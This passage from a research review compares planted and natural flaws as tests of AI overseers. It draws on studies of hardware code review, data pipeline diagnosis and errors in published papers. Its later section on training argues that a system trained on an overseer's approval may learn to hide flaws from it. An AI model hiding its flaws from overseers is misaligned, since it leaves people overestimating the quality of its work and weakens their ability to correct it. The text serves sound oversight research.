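In the deletions it missed, the system had answered "unknown" because it couldn't find a relevant passage. Counting those answers as catches would raise the detection rate for deletions to 100%, but "unknown" is a poor indicator of whether evidence is missing. The system also gave that answer in about 40% of its assessments of 26 real economics papers. On five of those papers, two human annotators had both found relevant evidence in 19 of the 22 cases where the system answered "unknown".

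A program can easily confirm that someone deleted a passage but not, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that the study fails the requirement.

Mechanical planting can also make the flaw easy to detect. In an early version of this test, a keyword search found every flaw because the planted sentences contained its search phrases. After the researchers rewrote the flaws without those phrases, the search found two of eleven.

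With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o, the system detected all 22 added flaws, but in 18 of those comparisons it also objected to the same point in the unaltered study. If a catch counts only when the system accepts the original, as in *EngTrace*, the detection rate falls from 100% to 18% (4 of 22).

### What a program can't confirm

The main advantage of confirming flaws mechanically is that a test can become harder without its labels becoming less reliable. If Lean rejects a proof, for example, the proof is broken even if every overseer approves it. In *Tampered ML*, by contrast, the hardest pairs had the least reliable labels.

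But this advantage applies only to flaws that a program can recognise. Che and colleagues ran automatic checks on 1,527 Lean statements, mostly AI-written translations of textbook exercises, already labelled for whether they matched the original wording. The strictest checks flagged 47 as unfaithful, and the labels agreed on 45. The other two were still false as written, because they fail when *n* = 0. But even a looser version of the checks found only 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but had a different meaning from the original, as if someone had translated "there are infinitely many primes" as "there is at least one prime".

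*FormalRx* (2026) plants flaws by altering Lean statements so that they still compile but no longer match the original problem. Lean can confirm that an altered statement compiles, but someone has to read both versions to judge whether the meaning has changed.

Mechanically confirmed flaws are a limited guide to natural ones. If a program can find a type of flaw by itself, a sensible company will run it before any review, so the natural flaws that reach the overseer will mostly be of other types. False theorems like those by Petrov and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because confirming them requires a solution that the overseer doesn't have.

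Planting copies of real errors, as Castro and colleagues did, makes the types of flaws more realistic. But it leaves out errors the team never noticed, and a copied error may still be easier to find than the original if the surrounding text reveals it.

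## Direct comparisons of planted and natural flaws

In a *matched comparison*, the same overseers look for planted and natural flaws in the same underlying items. If they catch more of one kind, it can't be because those items were shorter or covered an easier subject. Such comparisons are rare because someone has to find a natural flaw and plant another in the same piece of work.

### Real bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

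*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and natural flaws in 42 small circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Each design has a specification, a correct version and two faulty versions. An AI model wrote one of the faulty versions while trying to meet the specification, so its bug is natural. The other, called a mutant, is the correct version with one change made automatically. Simulations confirmed that both faulty versions produce wrong outputs.

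Twelve AI models reviewed the versions one at a time, without running them, and judged whether each met its specification:

| | Test with real bugs | Test with mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct versions rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models caught 94.4% of real bugs and 98.2% of mutants, so they missed real bugs about three times as often. Someone who used the mutant results to estimate how many real bugs get through would expect 18 of every 1,000, but the models would miss about 56.

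The correct versions were identical in both tests, so the small difference in how often the models rejected them is variation between runs. Rejecting correct code was the models' main weakness. On a larger set of 114 designs, they rejected correct code 325 times and missed a bug 59 times. Testing with mutants would have revealed this weakness as well as testing with real bugs did, because the weakness doesn't depend on the flaws.

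The 504 judgements in each test come from 12 models reviewing the same 42 designs, so they aren't independent. Mahmud reports a p-value below 0.001, but the calculation treats the judgements as independent. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, missed nine of the real bugs. The other 11 models had 19 misses in total and no more than three each, so all 19 could come from the same three designs.

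The direction of the gap is more convincing than its size. Excluding Llama, the models still missed 19 real bugs and only 5 mutants. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, one missed equal numbers, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no real bugs. However, the designs are short, and all the real bugs came from one family of code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder.

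The study also improves on most collections of natural flaws by using a simulation to identify bugs, so its sample isn't limited to those a reviewer had already caught.

### False bugs and catches for the wrong reason

Mahmud began with 120 designs and removed six whose "bugs" turned out not to be real. In three, the AI-written code had the same logic as the correct version but contained an explicit delay, so the simulated output arrived slightly too late for the automatic test. The other three failed only because of how the simulator handled the circuit's startup.

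The reviewers had accepted these six designs in 59 of 72 reviews. Those 59 acceptances had counted as misses and made up half of the apparent misses on the original 120 designs. Before the audit, most models also seemed especially poor at catching bugs from a specially trained version of the code-writing model, missing between 30% and 50% of them. The three designs with delays accounted for all of those misses.

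Two of the six designs also had mutants. If Mahmud had kept those two in the matched comparison, and the models had accepted them at the average rate for the six, the number of missed real bugs would have risen from 28 to about 48. False bugs in the natural sample make natural flaws look harder to catch, as equivalent mutants do for planted flaws. The audit focused on designs whose outputs differed only slightly from the correct ones, so a few false bugs may remain.

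The verdicts can also overstate how many bugs the reviewers find. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rejected 59% of the correct versions in the set of 114 designs. A reviewer like this will reject most faulty code too, whether or not it has found the bug. GPT-4.1 missed one real bug and one mutant in the matched comparison, so its results are weak evidence about whether real bugs or mutants are harder to find.

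Mahmud therefore had two AI models judge the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections in the larger set, which contains 97 natural bugs and 17 that engineers planted by hand. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the judges had labelled as a false claim. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of cases. When the 59 outright misses are included, the reviewers correctly identified about 90% of the bugs. Llama did much worse, rejecting 74% of the faulty versions but correctly explaining what was wrong with only 41%.

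Nobody has run the same check for the mutants. The gap could be wider if a catch required naming the defect, because a single swapped symbol is probably easier to explain than a misunderstanding of the specification.

### Bug detectors trained on planted bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) found a far larger gap. The researchers trained a small language model to find places in Python code where the programmer had used the wrong variable. The training examples started as correct functions, and a program then swapped in another variable at random in half of them.

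The detector was nearly perfect on new functions with bugs planted in the same way. When the researchers replaced the planted bugs with real wrong-variable bugs from GitHub, the share of bugs it found fell by 56%, and the share of its alarms that were right fell by 7%. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, only 3% of its alarms were right, mostly because real bugs are rare.

The planted and real bugs were the same type, so reweighting the results by type would not have closed this gap. A random swap can put a variable where it makes no sense, such as a customer's name in a tax calculation. Programmers are more likely to confuse two variables with similar names or purposes, and those mistakes are probably much harder to notice.

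Part of the gap must come from the training, though. The detector had learned what randomly planted bugs look like, whereas a general-purpose AI reviewer may not have been trained on any. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who train an overseer on planted flaws and then test it on more flaws from the same source. He and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second training stage with a few hundred real bugs and a lot of correct code.

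### Planted faults and real incidents in data pipelines

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) tested AI agents on data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw records into reports. The agent learns that something has gone wrong, such as an incorrect revenue figure, and has to identify the table, query or setting that caused it. An overseer's job is harder in one respect, because the overseer doesn't know at the start whether there is a fault.

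The researchers planted faults such as duplicate records and renamed columns. They took real incidents from public code repositories, keeping those where the problem appeared before the developers' fix and disappeared afterwards. They made two comparisons, each with three models:

| Model | Planted faults diagnosed | Real incidents diagnosed | Attempts on real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | | |
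| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% | 20 |
| *Second comparison* | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% | 40 |

In the first comparison, the three models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults. Random orders would match one time in six, and most people would have predicted that GPT-5 would beat a smaller version of itself and an older small model. There were also only ten real incidents, with two attempts at each. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at 46% to 88% for GPT-5 and 23% to 68% for GPT-5-mini. The data therefore can't firmly establish which of these two is better on real incidents, let alone that planted faults predict the ranking of overseers in general.

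The second comparison used about 40 incidents and newer models, and the order was again the same. But GPT-5.6 Sol did 28 percentage points better on real incidents than on planted faults, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did 36 points worse. Estimates based on the planted faults would have badly underestimated how well GPT-5.6 Sol handled real incidents and badly overestimated DeepSeek V4 Flash, so no single correction would have fixed both.

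The planted and real faults were almost completely different in kind. Nearly all the real incidents in the first comparison were logic errors, in which the pipeline ran normally but calculated the wrong thing. Many of the planted faults were structural problems, and some triggered an error message. Kwok and colleagues warn against treating the planted faults as typical of natural ones.

A model's score on planted faults also depends heavily on the mix of fault types. The researchers separately counted correct diagnoses for which the agent had looked at enough of the relevant evidence. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time with duplicate records and off-by-one dates, but only 8% of the time with renamed columns. The same model would have scored much lower on a test with a larger share of renamed columns.

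### Real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built entirely from natural errors. The researchers collected withdrawn papers and comments from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research. An AI model narrowed these to about 27,000 complaints that pointed to a specific part of a paper. The researchers then excluded older papers and errors that a reader couldn't find from the paper alone, which left 273. From these, they kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that were still visible in an archived copy, leaving 91 errors in 83 papers.

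In a 2025 test of ten models on natural errors, OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of them, and the next best model found 10.1%. In *To Err Is Human*, a checker built on GPT-5 found 60% of the mistakes that researchers had planted in AI papers. The two tests differ in too many other ways to conclude from these numbers that natural errors are about three times as hard to find.

The studies used different models and very different errors. In SPOT, 27 of the 91 errors are duplicated or manipulated images. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found none of these but found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs. The researchers had also removed many image errors so that they wouldn't dominate the set, so the overall 21.1% depends on how many they chose to keep.

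The measured catch rate also depends on the scoring. SPOT gives credit only if the model reports the right location and another AI model agrees that it has described the same error. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used a grader that accepts any logically equivalent description, and checked its decisions by hand. They tested newer systems on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 90%.

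These scores can't be compared directly with the original 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the tool is also wide, about 73% to 98%, because there were so few errors. Some of the errors, along with the notices or comments explaining them, may have been in the newer model's training data. Son and colleagues used only papers published since 2024 to avoid this problem, but this precaution becomes less effective as newer models arrive. A collection of known natural errors therefore gradually becomes unusable, whereas researchers can plant new flaws whenever they need them.

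SPOT's false-alarm figures are even harder to compare. Son and colleagues assume that their list of errors is complete, so they count every other reported error as false. By this rule, only 6.1% of o3's reports were right. They justify the assumption with case studies in which the models' other reports were generally mistaken. But in *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83%) that the checker reported in published papers, although most were minor. Published papers evidently contain many unlisted errors, and a good overseer could lose points in SPOT for finding them.

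### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The gap between planted and natural flaws probably has several causes, though most of the evidence for them is indirect.

Mahmud suggests that the models may have caught more mutants because a planted flaw stands out from the work around it. A mutant has one wrong symbol in otherwise correct code, while a model that misunderstands a specification writes a whole design consistent with its misunderstanding. One test would be to rewrite the code around each mutant to fit the error and see whether the detection rate falls. Some support comes from the study by Castro and colleagues, in which the coding agent caught planted errors without help only when another part of its instructions contradicted them.

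Where the flaw occurs may also matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted errors in multiplication with a language model's own. The researchers took 100 of the model's wrong calculations and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point where each one first went wrong. Nearly all of the natural errors appeared among the planted ones, and the planting program was often quite likely to produce them. Yet training the model on planted errors failed to teach it to correct its own.

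One possible explanation is that natural errors tend to occur where the model is confused, whereas a planted error can fall on a step the model would have got right. An overseer with similar weaknesses to the system it reviews could therefore catch a planted error easily, because it knows the right answer, but miss a natural one because it shares the confusion that caused it. This study measured training rather than detection, so it doesn't test whether this happens to overseers.

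Planted flaws also tend to be of different types from natural ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) classified 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* and then planted similar errors by replacing words or numbers. Their planted errors cover seven of the newspaper's eleven error categories, and the other four account for 26% of the real errors. They dropped one category, in which a related but wrong term replaces the right one, because their replacements often left the text correct. Wrong names and job titles make up 45% of the planted errors but 24% of the real ones.

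The types of error also depend on who makes them. In 49 of the newspaper's corrections (21%), the writer had used the characters for a different word that sounds the same, lost or added zeros, or given the wrong unit or period. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such error among 620 false answers in two collections of AI errors. A test based on journalists' mistakes would therefore be a poor guide to how well an overseer checks AI-written text. Severity can also differ, as it did between the inserted bugs and the previously caught bugs in the CriticGPT study.

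Natural flaws are also more likely to span several places. In 30 of the 234 newspaper corrections, the error involved a whole phrase, so replacing one word couldn't reproduce it. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in programming exercises. Most of the AI-written imitations of students' work contained one isolated bug, usually a wrong condition or an error at the edge of a range. Real students more often chose the wrong approach or made several mistakes at once.

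People who compared the programs nevertheless rated the imitations as more plausible than the students' real errors (an average of 4.27 versus 3.78). They also judged 84% of the imitations to be human work. The researchers explain that the rating scale favoured errors with a single recognisable misconception. Asking people whether planted flaws look realistic may therefore lead a researcher to keep flaws of that kind and discard those that most resemble natural ones.

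### Natural flaws that someone has already found

Most collections of natural flaws contain only those that someone has found. *Nikkei* had to notice an error before it could print a correction, and developers had to fix an incident before Kwok and colleagues could use it. SPOT is especially selective, since a reader or author had to notice the error and the authors then had to admit it.

This usually makes the natural sample too easy. However, authors and reviewers catch many of the most obvious errors before publication, which makes the sample harder.

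A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Half of all flaws are conspicuous, with a 90% chance of being caught at each review, and the other half are subtle, with a 30% chance. The overseer has the same chances as everyone else who reviews the work:

| Set of flaws | Share that are conspicuous | Overseer's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 50% | 60% |
| Caught at the first review | 75% | 75% |
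| Missed at the first review | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Missed at the first review, caught at the second | 30% | 48% |
| Missed at both reviews | 2% | 31% |

The overseer is equally good in every row, and all of these flaws are natural. Planted flaws that the overseer catches 60% of the time will look harder to catch than natural flaws collected from the first review, but easier than ones collected from published errors that readers noticed later. Researchers making a matched comparison therefore need to state where their natural flaws came from and who had already looked for them.

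The last row is the most worrying for published research. Jayaram and colleagues say that a single automated review would have caught more than half the errors in the retracted papers before submission. Even if they are right, such a review might not catch half of all errors in the literature, because SPOT includes only errors that someone has noticed.

### Training an AI system on the overseer's approval

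As Bowkis and colleagues argue, an AI system trained to win approval will tend to keep making the errors its overseer misses. Training filters natural flaws much as a review does, because only the flaws the overseer catches lower the system's reward.

Let *p* be the chance that the overseer catches a particular flaw. In the simplest case, training removes exactly the flaws that the overseer caught, so a flaw survives with probability 1 − *p*. The detection rate on the surviving flaws is

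average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ average of (1 − *p*) = average of *p* − (variance of *p* ÷ (1 − average of *p*)).

The rate falls whenever some flaws are easier to catch than others, and it falls further the more they differ. In the example, the variance is 0.09, so the rate drops from 60% to 37.5% (0.6 − 0.09 ÷ 0.4), which matches the table's figure for flaws missed at the first review.

Suppose the system made 100 flaws in a batch of work before training and now makes 40, of which the overseer catches 15 and misses 25. A researcher who still uses the old set of planted flaws will measure a detection rate of 60%. Dividing 15 by 0.6 gives an estimated total of 25 flaws, so the researcher will conclude that the overseer missed 10.

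Training still made the work better in this example, because the overseer missed 40 flaws before training and only 25 afterwards. The danger is that people will overestimate its quality. The outcome could be worse if the system learned to hide its flaws instead of avoiding them. If all 50 conspicuous flaws became subtle, the overseer would miss 70 of the 100 flaws.

On the other hand, training might remove subtle flaws along with conspicuous ones. A system that learns to check its calculations could make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and the detection rate might hardly change. Saunders and colleagues found that flaws in the summaries of larger models were harder to criticise usefully. This fits the argument that training removes mainly conspicuous flaws, but the larger models were also more capable. A better test would repeat a matched comparison on the same AI system before and after training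 it on an overseer's approval. None of the comparisons described here does this.

The argument also applies without training. If a company discards all the work its overseer rejects, every flaw in the work it uses is one the overseer missed.

### How the planting method changes the direction of the gap

Planted flaws can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending mainly on the planter's goal. Flaws made by a program's random changes, which aren't designed to be hard to spot, were easier than natural ones for both Mahmud's reviewers and the bug detectors. When contractors had to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, those bugs were harder for people to find than previously caught ones. Ebadian and colleagues removed the planted flaws that a panel of models could find, which also makes the remaining ones harder to catch.

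Even small changes to the method can make a difference. Mahmud's full set of 50 mutants, including the 42 in the matched comparison, used six kinds of automatic change, and the twelve reviewers missed some kinds more often than others:

| Change to the correct design | Mutants missed |
|---|---|
| Swapping the two outcomes of a condition | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| Reversing the signal that resets the circuit | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
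| Changing a number by one | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| Reversing a test of equality | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| Swapping one operator for another | 1 of 168 (0.6%) |
| Swapping "and" and "or" | 0 of 132 (0%) |

The reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs in the matched comparison. If Mahmud had planted only mutants with swapped outcomes, the reviewers would have missed planted bugs at almost the same rate as real ones. With only swapped logical operators, they would have appeared to catch every bug. These figures are uncertain because the 120 reviews of swapped outcomes cover only ten mutants, but they show how a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the same reviewers without making an obvious mistake.

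Harder planted flaws aren't necessarily more realistic. Some AI safety researchers propose testing overseers on failures that are known to be bad without relying on the overseer's judgment. Failures designed to get past the overseer could lead us to underestimate how many ordinary mistakes it catches, but they may better represent the flaws that remain after an AI is trained on the overseer's approval.

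Yip and colleagues recommend getting the ratio of the natural detection rate to the planted one from an outside source, and a matched comparison can provide it. For Mahmud's reviewers as a group, the ratio is 94.4 ÷ 98.2, or 0.96. In the second comparison by Kwok and colleagues, it is about 1.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol but 0.12 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A ratio measured with one overseer may therefore be useless for another, and it will go out of date if training changes the natural flaws.
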